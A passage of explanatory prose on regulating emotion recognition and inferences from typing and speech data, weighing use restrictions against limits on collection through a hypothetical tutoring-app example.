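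The AI Act's guidelines similarly allow a college to use emotion recognition in role-play exercises to train actors or teachers, provided that the results can't affect their grades. Rules like this preserve useful applications, but people have to trust companies to follow them. A company that has stored an estimate may also change its policy, be bought or be hacked, and it is hard to prove that a particular estimate caused someone to lose a job or pay more.

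Limiting collection avoids most of these problems, because a company can't misuse data it never had. This would work well for typing, where a law could require assistants to send only the finished text unless the user asks for a feature that needs the timing. It would work less well for speech. A strict limit could also prevent useful research on Parkinson's disease or make adaptive tools worse for people with disabilities. Letting people consent to exceptions would partly solve this, but only if companies didn't ask too often.

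These approaches can be combined. In the tutoring case, the law could require typing-rhythm data to stay on the tablet, prohibit inferring ethnicity from an accent, and allow an estimate of maths level only for teaching, with a right for the pupil to see it and ask a teacher to reassess it. The rule on maths estimates would be the hardest to write, because every school has legitimate reasons to judge its pupils' maths ability. A useful test might be whether the company can justify the estimate with work that the pupil and her teacher can check, such as the fractions she got wrong, and not only with how she held the pen.
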